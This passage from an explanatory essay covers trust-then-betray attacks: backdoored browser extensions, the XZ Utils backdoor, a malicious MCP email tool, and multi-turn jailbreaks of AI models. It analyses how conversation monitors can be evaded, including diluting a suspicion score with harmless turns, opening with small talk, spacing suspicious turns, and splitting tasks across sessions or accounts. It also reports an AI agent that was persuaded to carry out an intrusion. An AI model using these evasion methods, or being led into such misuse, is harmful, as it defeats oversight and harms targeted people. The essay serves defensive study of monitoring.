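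Redemption rules matter only to attackers who want to keep their accounts. If buying a new account is cheaper than behaving well for ten intervals, the attacker will abandon the old one, however fair or strict the rule is. The prices of payment company accounts in the last section suggest that buying is often cheaper, since six months of history added only about $21 to the price.

US credit bureaus have a redemption rule: they delete an ordinary bad debt after seven years, so that people who once failed to pay can borrow again. The Federal Reserve warns that an invented borrower gets the same fresh start if the lender has recorded the bust-out as a credit loss, and the fraudster can then build up the identity and use it again. Trying to find the borrower is a good way to tell an invented one from an honest defaulter, who is a real person. But the search costs money, and many lenders may decide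 that a single unpaid card isn't worth it.

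## Software that behaves well until it is trusted

A software publisher can update a program for all its existing users at once, whereas a dishonest seller has to win each new order. Many programs update themselves, so the publisher can change the code after a user or store has approved it. Somebody who installed a harmless program in 2019 may be running very different code today. Attackers have exploited this through browser extensions, Linux software and a tool for AI agents.

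### Five extensions and one update

Browser extensions are small programs that add features to a browser, and many can read every page their user opens. *4.3 Million Browsers Infected*, a December 2025 report by Koi, a firm that sells monitoring of extensions, describes a group that Koi calls ShadyPanda.

The group was not patient in its early known schemes. In 2023, it published 145 wallpaper and productivity extensions (20 for Google's Chrome and 125 for Microsoft's Edge) that secretly earned commission on users' online purchases. In early 2024, it moved on to redirecting users' searches. The stores removed these extensions within weeks or months.

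Five other extensions lasted much longer. Three dated from 2018 or 2019, including Clean Master, which had over 200,000 installs. According to Koi, all five were harmless for years and gained "Featured" and "Verified" status. In mid-2024, when they together had about 300,000 users, an automatic update added a backdoor, a hidden way for an outsider to control a program. Every hour, the extensions fetched new instructions and ran them with full access to the browser. They recorded every site the user visited, but switched to harmless behavior if someone opened the browser's tools for inspecting code.

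Most of the 4.3 million in the report's title comes from a parallel operation. Around 2023, the publisher of Clean Master on Edge launched five more Edge extensions, which reached over four million installs, three million of them for a start page called WeTab. Koi calls only two of the five comprehensive spyware, and does not describe a clean period before the spying began. Information Age's *Four million browsers infected with spyware* reports that WeTab's publishers say their own checks found no backdoor or malicious behaviour. Only the backdoored extensions, whose 300,000 users make up about 7% of the total, are therefore evidence of software that turned harmful after years of good behaviour.

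Koi presents those years as a deliberate strategy. This is hard to prove, because an honest developer can also sell an extension or turn to crime later, with the same result for users.

The good record probably did more to attract users than to weaken the stores' checks. The wallpaper extensions also passed review, without a long record of harmless behavior. A brand-new extension with the backdoor might therefore have passed too, but it would have started with no users.

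### What the stores checked

Google periodically re-examines published extensions, according to its *Chrome Web Store review process*, whereas Koi claims that stores do not monitor extensions after examining them at submission. Every submission to Google goes through the same review system, however long the developer has been publishing, but reviewers may look more closely at new developers, new extensions and large code changes. An established developer therefore avoids some of the extra scrutiny, though a large code change can bring it back.

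Updates need a new review on both Chrome and Edge, according to Google's *Update your Chrome Web Store item* and Microsoft's documentation. Google's *Skip review* describes an exemption for updates that change only certain safe filtering rules. These pages describe current practice, which may be stricter than it was in mid-2024.

The backdoor still operated for more than a year, partly because these extensions downloaded some of their code after review. Microsoft's *Developer policies* forbid an extension from downloading and running a script that doesn't fit the extension's described function, but reviewers can't inspect a script that the attacker hasn't written yet.

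Koi's *DarkSpectre*, a follow-up report, describes an extension that waited three days after installation and then acted on only about 10% of page loads. A reviewer who tested it on the first day would have missed this behavior, and one who waited three days and then opened five pages would still have had about a 59% chance of missing it.

The store badges offered less protection than users might have assumed. Microsoft tells users on the label of Edge's Featured badge that it has verified the extension, but it states in its documentation for developers that the badge "is not a judgment of safety".

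After Koi's first report, Microsoft told Infosecurity Magazine that it had removed all the extensions identified as malicious from its store (*ShadyPanda's Seven-Year Campaign Infects 4.3M Chrome and Edge Users*). Google confirmed to Fox News that none of the listed extensions remained in its store. Removing an extension from a store does not always stop it from running where it is already installed. Google's policy is to disable malware on every device, but after an ordinary takedown the extension can keep running for several weeks.

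Koi then linked more than 100 other extensions to the group, which raised Koi's count of affected users to 5.6 million. Nine were actively malicious. More than 85 others had clean code, but Koi calls them "sleepers" because they shared infrastructure with the harmful ones. The label is a prediction about what their publishers will do. A store that acts on it may punish honest developers, but waiting may leave it too late to protect users.

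Other popular extensions have changed in the same way. According to Chipp.in, one extension for unblocking websites had over six million Chrome users, a 4.7-star rating and a Featured badge. In July 2025, its version 5.5.0 began collecting users' conversations with AI systems by default. DomainTools' *The AI Frame Campaign Continues* calls the general strategy "deploy clean, update dirty" and describes it as common.

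In 2026, Google changed several of its rules, although its announcements don't mention ShadyPanda. *Chrome Web Store policy updates* (Walton, 2026) announced that developers must tell users if they change how they handle data after installation. A criminal would ignore this rule, but it gives Google a clear reason to remove an extension that starts collecting data without telling users.

Bay (2026) announced in *Chrome Web Store updates* that Google would end the Featured badge later that year, give recent reviews more weight in ratings, and limit each publisher to two extensions by default. Under that limit, ShadyPanda would have needed ten accounts to publish the 20 wallpaper extensions it released on Chrome under one name. The limit would have done little against Clean Master, which needed only one account. Recent reviews are also a weak defence against spying, because users can't complain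 about something they haven't noticed.

Microsoft has kept its badge, which it now updates every 15 days, and says it has automated many review checks without lowering its standards (Microsoft, 2026). A year and a half earlier, it had introduced a faster review queue for widely used extensions with a good submission record (Microsoft, 2025). The company promised that these quicker reviews would be just as thorough, but an extension like Clean Master could have qualified for them. None of these announcements introduces a waiting period before an update reaches users.

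### Trusting one file or its publisher

Windows makes it harder for a malicious version of a program to benefit from an earlier version's good record. Its SmartScreen feature checks programs from the internet before they run and warns users about unfamiliar ones. According to Microsoft's documentation, it considers the reputations of both the exact file and its publisher. SmartScreen identifies a file by its hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the contents, so even a tiny change to the file produces a different hash. It identifies a publisher by the digital certificate used to sign the file.

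Suppose a developer builds up a clean record for an unsigned program and then adds a backdoor. The new version has a new hash and no reputation, so users see a warning. Microsoft gives no exact threshold, but says it can take several weeks and hundreds of clean installs before the warnings stop. If the developer had signed both versions as the same publisher, the second could inherit the first's reputation and run without a warning. Automatic updates extend this trust further because they replace the old version without asking the user.

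Trusting only exact files causes problems for honest developers. If a file takes four weeks to build a reputation and the developer releases a new version every two weeks, every version triggers warnings, including those that fix security holes. Microsoft therefore advises developers to sign every release.

Windows 11 also has a stricter feature, Smart App Control, which checks all the code a program loads, while SmartScreen checks only the program the user opens (text/plain, *Smart App Control*, 2026). Microsoft's cloud service judges whether a program is likely to be safe. If it can't decide, Smart App Control blocks unsigned code but allows a program signed with a certificate from a recognised authority, according to Microsoft's *Smart App Control*.

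An attacker may be able to earn a good label from this service quickly. Elastic's *Dismantling Smart App Control* describes a 2024 test in which a sample program received one about two hours after running on a single machine. SmartScreen appeared to require wider use first. The test does not show how often this would work, and Microsoft may have changed the service since. But if it did work reliably, an attacker would need only one computer and a few hours to get a file trusted.

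Elastic's researchers also altered parts of a trusted program without losing its good label, which suggests that Smart App Control sometimes accepts files that merely resemble known ones. Even an exact match guarantees only that the file is the same, and its behaviour can still change. A program may contain harmful code that stays inactive until a certain date. It may also be a legitimate tool that runs whatever script it finds, and the researchers used one to avoid SmartScreen's warnings. The backdoored extensions' instructions also changed hourly, while the installed file could stay the same.

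Criminals can also exploit trust in signatures by obtaining certificates under false identities. Microsoft's *Exposing Fox Tempest* (2026) describes a group that created more than 1,000 fraudulent certificates through Microsoft's signing service and used them to sign malware for other criminals. Microsoft has revoked the certificates, but they were valid for only 72 hours, according to Malwarebytes' *Fake malware-signing service Fox Tempest dismantled by Microsoft* (2026), so they had little time to build a reputation that revocation could damage.

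That signing service officially costs about $10 a month and requires an identity check. SmartScreen still warns users at first, because a new publisher's signature has no reputation. But Smart App Control immediately accepts an unknown program with a valid signature, so an attacker who can get one doesn't need to behave well first.

### Two years of useful work on XZ Utils

In open-source projects, a person may decide whom to trust without any formal score. In 2021, a single volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained XZ Utils, a free set of compression tools included in most Linux systems. The programmer Russ Cox later used public emails and code changes to reconstruct how Collin lost control of the project.

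In October 2021, an account named Jia Tan sent the project a small, harmless improvement, and more followed. From April 2022, accounts under two other names complained on the mailing list about slow progress. One wrote that nothing would improve without a new maintainer. Collin answered that XZ was an unpaid hobby project and that long-term mental health problems had limited the time available for it. By the end of June, Collin described Jia Tan as practically a co-maintainer.

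Jia Tan could add code directly by the end of 2022 and published a first release in March 2023. That July, the account got Google's automated bug-testing service to stop testing a feature that the backdoor later used. This may have been preparation for the attack, since it weakened a check before the backdoor was added.

The backdoor was released in version 5.6.0 in February 2024, 28 months after the first contribution. Most of it was hidden in what looked like test data. The script that activated it was in the release package but missing from the public code repository, where other programmers would normally look. On affected systems, the backdoor let anyone with a secret key run commands through SSH, the standard program for logging in to Linux machines remotely.

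Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor by chance. While measuring a database's performance, Freund noticed that SSH logins were using too much processing power and taking about half a second longer than usual. Freund traced the delay to XZ and published a warning on 29 March, five weeks after the release.

Jia Tan's contributions were real, so they were good evidence of skill, but like a fraudster's early repayments, they were poor evidence of honesty. The complaints also put pressure on Collin to decide sooner. Many researchers suspect that the attacker controlled the complaining accounts, but nobody has proved it.

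Linux distributors received the package that a legitimate maintainer had released, so checking that the file was authentic would not have helped. Comparing the package with the public repository would have exposed the extra script, but that check was uncommon, and many packages have harmless differences from their repositories.

Delay gave the best protection. The backdoor had reached test editions of Debian and Fedora, two major versions of Linux, but not the stable editions that many servers run. Stable editions adopt new software months later, while ShadyPanda's update went to existing users automatically. Delay also holds back improvements, so distributors usually send urgent security fixes by a faster route. An attacker who can pass off a malicious change as an urgent fix avoids the delay. Waiting also helps only if somebody examines the software closely in the meantime, and Freund might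 not have noticed a backdoor that ran faster.

### A tool that copied an AI agent's email

AI agents often depend on tools that other people maintain. Many connect to them through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for AI systems to use outside services. One such tool, the package postmark-mcp, let agents send email through the delivery service Postmark. Its developer had no connection with Postmark but had copied the company's code.

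The package's first 15 versions did what users expected. In September 2025, version 1.0.16 added a single line of code that sent a hidden copy of every email to an address the developer controlled. The firm that exposed ShadyPanda found the change and estimated that around 300 organisations were using the package, assuming that a fifth of its roughly 1,500 weekly downloads led to real use.

The emails still reached the right people, so neither the agents nor their users had an obvious reason to suspect anything. Fifteen harmless versions gave little reason for trust, since a developer can publish several versions in a day.

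Users who accepted updates automatically had in effect approved any code the developer later published under the name postmark-mcp. A user who had approved only version 1.0.15 would have avoided the hidden copies, but would have had to check each later version before getting its improvements.

That protection fails when a tool runs on its provider's server, because the provider can change the code without releasing anything for the user to install. The agent's software could record the tool's description and ask for approval again if the description changes. But the server could start copying emails without changing the description, and users may not read new requests before approving them.

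A company can instead check what the tool does each time. For example, the company's mail system could compare the recipients of every outgoing message with those the agent had specified. This would reveal an extra address in the first malicious email, no matter how many harmless ones the tool had sent before. The company must route messages through a system that the tool's developer does not control, and write a separate check for each kind of harm.

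## AI conversations that turn harmful by small steps

The harm in a conversation with an AI model may not be visible in any one message, unlike a hidden copy of an email, which a company can catch by checking that email for the extra address. A user might ask where a named person works, which gym is closest to that office and when its evening classes end. Each question is ordinary, but a stalker could combine the answers to work out where to wait. If a monitor scores each message separately, there is no reason for it to block any of them.

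In 2024, Russinovich, Salem and Eldan described an attack they called Crescendo, which opens with innocent questions and moves towards a forbidden topic in small steps. Yan, Lin and colleagues report in *SafeDream* (2026) that it had a 98% success rate against GPT-4.

Yan and colleagues also measured how much a monitor loses by ignoring earlier turns. Five existing monitors that judge each turn separately caught 52–73% of a large set of gradual attacks and flagged 15–22% of harmless conversations. On average, the alarm came after the model had given a harmful answer. The team then trained small networks to tell attacks from harmless conversations on the same topics. A network that judged each turn separately scored the attack higher than the harmless conversation in 52% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. A network that followed the conversation from turn to turn did so in 91% of pairs,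 but in only 63% when the turns were shuffled.

### Two things that can change during a conversation

The model itself may become more compliant during a conversation, because each answer depends on everything said so far, including its own earlier answers. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *THRD*, argue that the effects of these turns accumulate and make a harmful answer more likely. For example, a model that has played a character for several turns may stay in that role when the requests become more harmful.

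Some of the evidence fits this. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) tested six open models. Four of them refused all 100 single-message jailbreaks, but when attackers spread a task over four turns, they succeeded against those four models 5% to 76% of the time. The attacks may have worked without the models becoming any less cautious, since a task split into pieces may never look harmful, and four turns also give an attacker more attempts. Corll cites research in which attacks over several turns worked about as well as repeated attempts at a single-turn attack.

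The monitor can also change. If it combines the scores of all turns into one score for the conversation, harmless turns may lower that score. This is dilution, and it is the only one of these changes in which a defence relaxes after calm. A long chat about recipes could help an attacker by diluting the score, but it would probably not make the model more compliant, because that effect comes from the suspicious steps themselves. An operator can distinguish the two cases with the reset test from the opening section by showing the monitor only the suspicious turns.

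A monitor can also try to track the model's compliance. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) measures whether the model has refused less often over roughly the last six turns. The measure recognises refusals crudely, by keywords, and its labels agreed with those of a published safety model on only 11.5% of 200 test turns. An attacker can also hide a decline in refusals by mixing in requests that the model is sure to refuse.

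### A score that harmless turns dilute

Corll's monitor sits between the user and the model and searches messages for phrases typical of attacks, such as attempts to give the model a new role. It doesn't use a second AI model, which would add 0.1 to 0.5 seconds to each request and could itself be attacked. Each type of phrase has a weight between 0.2 and 0.5, and a turn's score is the sum of the weights it triggers, up to 1.

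An obvious way to score the conversation is to average the scores of its turns, giving later turns more weight. This average can't exceed the highest turn score, so if no single turn reaches the threshold, the conversation won't either, however long the attack lasts. In a test of nine handwritten attacks, five scored between 0.3 and 0.5 against a threshold of 0.7, although every turn in them was suspicious.

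Corll therefore starts from the worst turn and adds to it:

score = highest turn score + 0.45 × share of turns that are suspicious + 0.15 × (number of phrase types − 1)

The monitor adds another 0.2 if the scores have risen over at least three turns in a row, and 0.7 if the user keeps sending nearly the same message. It caps the total at 1 and blocks the request if the total is 0.7 or higher.

In a test on 10,654 conversations, the formula caught 534 of 588 attacks (90.8%) and flagged 121 of 10,066 harmless conversations (1.20%). Almost all the harmless conversations were real chats, but Corll assembled nearly all the attacks from known attack sentences, sorted into the same types of phrase that the monitor looks for. The test is therefore weak evidence of how well the formula would catch attackers who word things differently. Attacks were also far more common in the test than they are likely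 to be in practice. If one conversation in 1,000 were an attack, only about 7% of the flagged conversations would be attacks.

The share of suspicious turns is the formula's weak point. Four suspicious turns of the same type, each worth 0.5, score 0.5 + 0.45 = 0.95 on their own. If the user adds sixteen harmless turns, the suspicious share falls to a fifth and the score falls to 0.5 + 0.09 = 0.59. That is below the threshold, although the same four turns are still there, and six harmless turns would have been enough to get below it.

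The score also depends on when a suspicious turn comes. A turn worth 0.5 scores 0.95 if it opens the conversation, because every turn so far is suspicious. After two harmless turns, the same turn scores 0.65 and passes, unless the software has some extra rule for short conversations. An attacker can therefore relax this monitor by making small talk first.

Corll's test attacks included 100 conversations that opened with harmless turns and then escalated. The monitor missed 15 of them because the opening diluted the score. The other 39 attacks it missed used only phrases worth 0.3, in too small a share of their turns to reach the threshold. With phrases that weak, an attacker can stay below it by making one turn in eight harmless.

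Giving more weight to the share of suspicious turns would not solve the problem. To catch four suspicious turns out of twenty, the weight would have to rise from 0.45 to 1. The monitor would then also block a conversation with one suspicious turn out of five, because the share is the same. Such a conversation could easily come from an honest user who phrased one request badly. In Corll's test, the monitor let through all 60 harmless conversations that had one suspicious turn among three or four harmless ones.

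The monitor could instead count suspicious turns, adding, say, 0.1125 for each one up to 0.45. Four suspicious turns would then score 0.95, no matter how many harmless turns surrounded them. But this would cause false alarms in long conversations. Suppose 2% of an honest user's turns contain a suspicious phrase worth 0.5. Two such turns are enough for a block, so the monitor would block about 1.6% of ten-turn conversations and 60% of hundred-turn ones.

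Dilution has a limit because the other two parts of the formula never fall. An attacker who uses three types of phrase, one of them worth 0.5, scores at least 0.8 no matter how many harmless turns follow.

The formula caught none of the Crescendo-style attacks. These attacks contain none of the phrases it searches for, so every turn scores zero and the attacker doesn't need to dilute anything. Corll treats this as a limit of phrase matching, and a better way of combining the scores would not help.

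### Adding up evidence that may not be there

Yan and colleagues built SafeDream, a monitor that looks for a better signal inside the model. At each turn, it reads the model's internal state, a list of 3,584 numbers, and reduces it to 69 numbers related to safety. A small network turns these into a risk score. SafeDream then keeps a cumulative sum of the risk above the usual level in harmless conversations.

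If the sum is high but still below the threshold, SafeDream simulates how the conversation might continue. It generates eight three-turn continuations using messages from past attacks and eight using harmless messages. If the attack messages would raise the sum much more than the harmless ones, SafeDream raises an alarm before the sum reaches the threshold.

On its main benchmark, SafeDream caught 88.7% of attacks, on average 1.11 turns before the model gave a harmful answer, with a false positive rate of 7.9%. It also caught 89.7% of attacks on SafeMTData, one of the datasets on which Corll's formula caught none. The improvement came from better evidence about each turn. Without the cumulative sum, SafeDream caught more attacks on its main benchmark (93.8%) but also flagged 13.8% of harmless conversations. The sum mainly reduced false alarms, because one odd turn no longer set off an alarm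 by itself.

An attacker might still be able to lower the sum between suspicious turns. SafeDream converts each risk score to log-odds, the logarithm of the risk divided by one minus the risk. Suppose harmless turns average −3. A turn with a risk of 27% has log-odds of about −1, which is 2 above that average, so it adds 2 to the sum. A turn with a risk of 2% has log-odds of about −3.9, which is 0.9 below it, so three such turns would cancel the suspicious one. This may be harder in practice because the model's internal state reflects the whole conversation, so a harmless message after several suspicious ones may still score as risky. The benchmark attacks were not designed to evade SafeDream, so its results don't show whether this would work.

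Pratap and colleagues got a very different result in August 2026. They audited a published type of monitor that reviews the conversation after every turn, and added their own cumulative sum to decide when to stop the conversation. The original monitor had a reported success rate of 93% on its own benchmark. In the audit, 2,526 of 6,000 four-turn conversations ended in a successful jailbreak, and the monitor raised an alarm in only 306 of those (12.1%). It also raised alarms in 523 of the other 3,474 conversations (15.1%), so alarms were slightly less likely in successful jailbreaks than in the other conversations.

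A cumulative sum is the fastest way to detect a change for a given rate of false alarms, but only if an attack raises the average score. In the audit, each turn looked polite and harmless, so the average score did not rise and the sum stayed near zero.

The audit did not test SafeDream, and the two tests differ in several ways.

| | SafeDream's tests | The audit |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence about each turn | The model's internal state, read by a network trained on similar attacks | Keywords in half the runs, a language model's judgement in the other half |
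| Attacks | Three existing benchmarks of gradual attacks | Tasks split over four turns |
| Models under attack | One, with 7 billion parameters | Six, with 14 to 35 billion |
| Conversations that should pass | Harmless chats on the same topics | Conversations without a successful jailbreak |
| Attacks caught | 88.7–91.8% | 12.11% |
| False positive rate | 6.6–8.0% | 15.1% |

The last difference makes the audit's false positive rate hard to interpret. The conversations without a jailbreak appear to include attacks that failed, so some of the 523 alarms may have been correct. The monitor's alarm may have stopped some of those attacks. This doesn't change the main finding that 88% of the successful jailbreaks set off no alarm. Pratap and colleagues also combined the results for keywords and for the language model, so one of the two may have done much better.

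SafeDream's results are more encouraging, but its method is harder to use because it needs access to the model's internal state, which customers of closed commercial models do not have. Its network was also trained on the same kinds of attack used in the tests, and Yan and colleagues say it may need retraining for new ones.

### Keeping suspicion from fading

The simplest remedy for dilution is to keep the highest score seen so far. The vLLM Semantic Router, open-source software that directs requests to different AI models, uses this rule. Harmless turns then can't lower the score, but if it is only the highest score of any single turn, persistence doesn't raise it either, so a conversation with four turns that each score 0.5 still scores 0.5.

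A monitor could instead keep the highest score the whole conversation has reached. The table shows the results of applying several rules to suspicious turns of the same type, each worth 0.5.

| Conversation | Weighted average | Highest turn | Corll's formula at the end | Highest value of the formula so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 suspicious turns | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 4 suspicious turns, then 16 harmless | 0.07 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
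| 16 harmless turns, then 4 suspicious | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| 2 harmless turns, 1 suspicious, 2 harmless | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

A monitor that keeps the highest value catches an attacker who behaves well after the suspicious turns, but misses one who behaves well before them. To catch both, the monitor could apply the formula to only the last four turns and keep the highest result. The third conversation would then score 0.95. An attacker could still get four suspicious turns through by spacing them out, but would need eleven harmless turns instead of six. This would take little extra effort for an attacker who uses a program to write the messages.

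#### Refusing everything after one refusal

THRD, a system built by Ma and colleagues, refuses every later request in a conversation once it has refused one. Until then, it uses a language model to rate the apparent harm of the current message from 1 to 5, check whether the conversation has been escalating, and judge whether the chatbot's last answer could help someone do harm. The last two checks count fully when the current message is rated 1, and their weight falls to zero at 5, because a message with that rating is alarming enough by itself. THRD refuses the request if the combined score passes 3.5.

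Against one strong automated attack, THRD reduced the success rate on a small open model from 86.7% to 1.59%. Without the permanent refusal, the rate was 5.15%, so some attacks succeeded after a first refusal. Removing the check on the conversation so far had a much larger effect, raising the rate to 26.07%. In tests of the same attack on two models, 71% of first refusals on one model and 82% on the other came on the second turn or later.

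The permanent refusal applies only after a first refusal, so it doesn't affect an attacker who never triggers one. Before that first refusal, THRD calculates a new score at every turn, and a harmless message can lower it.

Permanent refusal may badly disrupt honest users' conversations. If a monitor wrongly refuses 1% of harmless messages, a user who sends twenty has an 18% chance of losing the conversation before the end. When Ma and colleagues tested harmless messages that resemble dangerous ones, THRD raised the rate of wrongful refusals by only 2.8 percentage points on both models. But each test was a single message, so it could not measure the effect of permanent refusal. Ma and colleagues admit that the rule may be too strict for general-purpose systems and suggest a way to recover from it.

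#### Clearing the alert slowly

As a compromise, Mishra and colleagues suggest requiring "sustained low risk before clearing" an alert. A monitor might raise the alert at a risk score of 0.7 and lift it only after ten turns in a row below 0.3. They also suggest treating repeated scores just below the alert threshold as a warning sign. They give no figures for how well either suggestion works.

The compromise resembles a marketplace's redemption rule, but a record of good behaviour takes much less time to build in a conversation. A seller who needs ten good weeks must wait that long, while a program can send ten harmless messages in a minute or two. A rule based on elapsed time would slow the attacker down, but it would also keep an honest user under suspicion for longer.

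#### Reading the whole conversation again

A monitor can also read the entire conversation before each decision instead of keeping a running score. Its input then includes the suspicious turns, however many harmless ones surround them.

Mishra and colleagues tested this on artificial eight-turn conversations in which the user hid a harmful request among long harmless turns. Their simple weighted score ranked the attack above a harmless conversation in only 26% of pairs, worse than chance. Two published safety models that read the whole transcript ranked every pair correctly. On attacks written by people, one of them fell to 70%, while the other stayed above 99%. Reading the whole transcript therefore avoids the dilution in the scoring formula, but a model can still misjudge the conversation.

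The same researchers also found that a small change in threshold can greatly change such a monitor's results. They trained a small network on conversations like these and set its threshold at 0.476 so that it would catch 90% of the artificial attacks. It then flagged all the real harmless chats used to check it. When they raised the threshold to 0.492, it flagged none of 1,000 such chats and still caught all the attacks in the test. They had used those 1,000 chats to choose the new threshold, so the monitor could perform worse on other users' chats.

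The most direct test of dilution, in *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (Dai, Ji and colleagues, 2026), involved AI agents. The researchers built ReDiR, a defence against attacks that split a harmful task over several requests. Before each action, ReDiR compresses the whole history into eight lists of numbers and feeds them to the model. The researchers gave the model each harmful task openly, in one request, and kept the safe refusals. They then trained ReDiR to produce the same refusals when the task was split up. On 365 harmful tasks, ReDiR reduced the attack success rate from 48–66% to 0–8%, depending on the model. It caused no needless refusals on 50 harmless tasks.

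To test dilution, Dai and colleagues inserted up to eight harmless requests before the final harmful request in each of 30 harmful tasks. The agent carried out each harmless request, so the history filled with ordinary activity.

| Harmless requests added | File system tasks | Terminal tasks | Database tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 10% | 10% | 6.7% |
| 1 | 30% | 0% | 0% | 10.0% |
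| 2 | 20% | 0% | 0% | 6.7% |
| 4 | 30% | 0% | 0% | 10.0% |
| 8 | 20% | 0% | 0% | 6.7% |

The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded. The overall rate did not trend upward, and the researchers conclude that harmless history does not systematically weaken ReDiR. The file system tasks are a reason for caution, because successful attacks on them rose from zero to two or three out of ten. With only ten tasks of each type, this could be chance. But the file system was the only area in which ReDiR had been trained, so it should have been the safest.

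The test also covered only one model and a short history. ReDiR always compresses the past into the same eight lists, however many requests it contains, so a much longer run of harmless activity might still crowd out the evidence. Testing longer histories could show whether this happens, but no rule for remembering one conversation helps if the attacker spreads the task over several.

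## Slow probing and misuse spread over many AI sessions and accounts

A monitor that reads only one conversation at a time starts each one with an empty record. An attacker can therefore get a suspicion score of zero immediately by opening a new chat, while a slow-drip attacker has to wait for the score to fall. If the provider keeps a record for each account, opening a second account has the same effect.

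An attacker loses nothing by starting a new session, because the earlier answers are still on the attacker's computer. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) describes a user who asks for help moving a website, then for a password-reset email, and later for help tidying demo content. Together, the results make a kit for stealing passwords, but the last request is suspicious only when seen alongside the earlier ones.

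### Probing a classifier with similar queries

Providers of image classifiers faced this problem before chatbots were common. An attacker can often make a classifier mislabel a picture by changing it slightly. Even an attacker who sees only the labels can find such a change by trial and error, submitting thousands of nearly identical versions. These queries look suspicious when viewed together, even though each one looks harmless by itself.

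In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) built a detector that stores each account's recent queries. It raises an alarm if the average distance between a new picture and the k most similar stored ones is too small. The provider can then ban the account and clear its stored queries. Chen and colleagues measured how many accounts an attacker would need, since each detection uses one up.

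Such a store has a limited size, so it also misses attacks below a certain rate. Suppose it holds 1,000 queries and the detector averages each new query's distance to the 50 most similar. An attacker who sends one attack query in every 25 never has more than 40 in the store. At least ten of the 50 are then unrelated pictures, which may raise the average enough to avoid an alarm. However, the attacker now needs 250,000 queries in total to send 10,000 attack queries.

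Later detectors changed what they store. *Blacklight* (2020) criticised the earlier detector for clearing its store after each detection, which let a persistent attacker continue from other accounts. *MalProtect* (2023), which protects malware classifiers, pools all users' queries in a sliding window because an attacker can open many accounts.

Attackers can still evade detectors that pool queries. Feng and Hooda (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, presented an attack in which the attacker uses the first queries to learn how a detector works, then designs the rest to avoid it. On several datasets, this raised the attack success rate against recent detectors from almost 0% to almost 100%.

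Researchers are still finding ways around these detectors. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) reports that a randomised attack evades Blacklight because the attack's queries no longer share the similarities that Blacklight checks for. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) proposes a new variant of these detectors and points out that they can also flag honest users. Stills from a security camera look alike, for example, so a detector of similar queries may flag the camera's owner.

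### How much a fresh session helps

The pieces of a harmful task for an AI model need not resemble each other. Isak and Dressman gave nine models the same pieces of two harmful tasks, and counted an attempt as successful if it produced at least half of what the task required. Attempts succeeded 18.7% of the time when all the pieces were in one message, 26% when they were in successive messages of one conversation, and 37.4% when each had its own session. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 were not noticeably more vulnerable when the pieces were separated.

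*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) found a much larger effect with AI agents that operate databases, file stores and other business software. Its benchmark, DecompBench, has 253 harmful tasks, which another model split into an average of six pieces each. The researchers cleared the conversation after each piece to imitate an attacker who uses a new account for each one.

Six of the seven agents refused 88–96% of the tasks when given them whole. When the tasks were split into pieces, they refused at least one piece in only 6–17% of tasks, and the rate of full success rose from at most 2.8% to 43–68%. Most of the remaining failures happened because agents couldn't operate the software. A small model without safety training was no substitute for splitting, because it refused none of the whole tasks but completed none of them either.

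Screening each piece separately would have caught few of these attacks. Three safety models judged about 97% of the pieces harmless. If a model's errors were independent from piece to piece, it would flag something in roughly a sixth of six-piece tasks. But all the pieces of a DecompBench task change the same company's systems, so that company could still notice the combined result. A provider can't see the combined result if the attacker only collects answers and assembles them elsewhere.

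Attackers already spread misuse over many AI sessions. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) cites an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. An AI agent carried out 80–90% of the intrusion after the attackers had persuaded it, over many sessions, that it was doing authorised security tests.

### One record for each account

The simplest remedy is to track an account's requests across all its sessions. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) built a test for such defences in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*. They argued that the tasks in earlier safety tests were either too easy, because weak models without safeguards could already do them, or too mild, because well-guarded models did not refuse them.

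They had a model write thousands of multiple-choice questions and kept only those that strong models agreed on, weak models got wrong, and a safety-trained model refused to answer. About 1% passed, leaving 50 biology questions, plus a smaller set on cybersecurity. The attacker used a weak model to split each biology question into harmless-looking ones, sent those to a strong model, and had the weak model work out the answer from the replies. The table compares this attack with asking directly and with the most successful of four jailbreak methods.

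| Strong model | Correct when asked directly | Best jailbreak | Split questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1% | 19% | 51% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3% | 47% | 46% |
| o3 | 31% | 57% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65% | 89% | 82% |

Splitting helped most with the models that refused most often, while jailbreaks were enough for the more permissive models. The scores overstate what the attacker learned, since random guessing among four options scores 25% on average.

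Split questions were also harder to detect. A safety model that judged each prompt separately rated a harmful prompt as riskier than a harmless one in 60% of pairs, and in 76% after training on this kind of attack. A monitor that reads an account's latest requests together can do better, but an attacker can send enough harmless requests to push the harmful ones out of the monitor's window.

Brown and colleagues therefore kept each user's 30 most suspicious prompts, however old, so that harmless requests could not push out more suspicious ones. A language model then read the prompts together. With the larger of two models, this raised the share of correctly ranked pairs from 71% to 86%. The method's alarms also lost less accuracy than those from judging prompts separately when harmful prompts were rarer. At a setting that caught 90% of attacks, only about 19% of its alarms were correct when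 one prompt in ten was harmful, and 14% when one in 1,000 was. When prompts were judged separately, the share of correct alarms fell from 16% to 0.3%.

Giving a model the full history works less well than giving it only the most suspicious parts. Azarafrooz compared a monitor that read each session separately, one that read every message in order, and one that kept only the 50 most suspicious fragments. When each session looked harmless by itself, the first two caught about half as many attacks, even though the histories fitted easily into the model's input, while the third kept its detection rate. The test used one family of models and two sets of 54 scenarios, so it is better evidence for the general pattern than for any exact rate.

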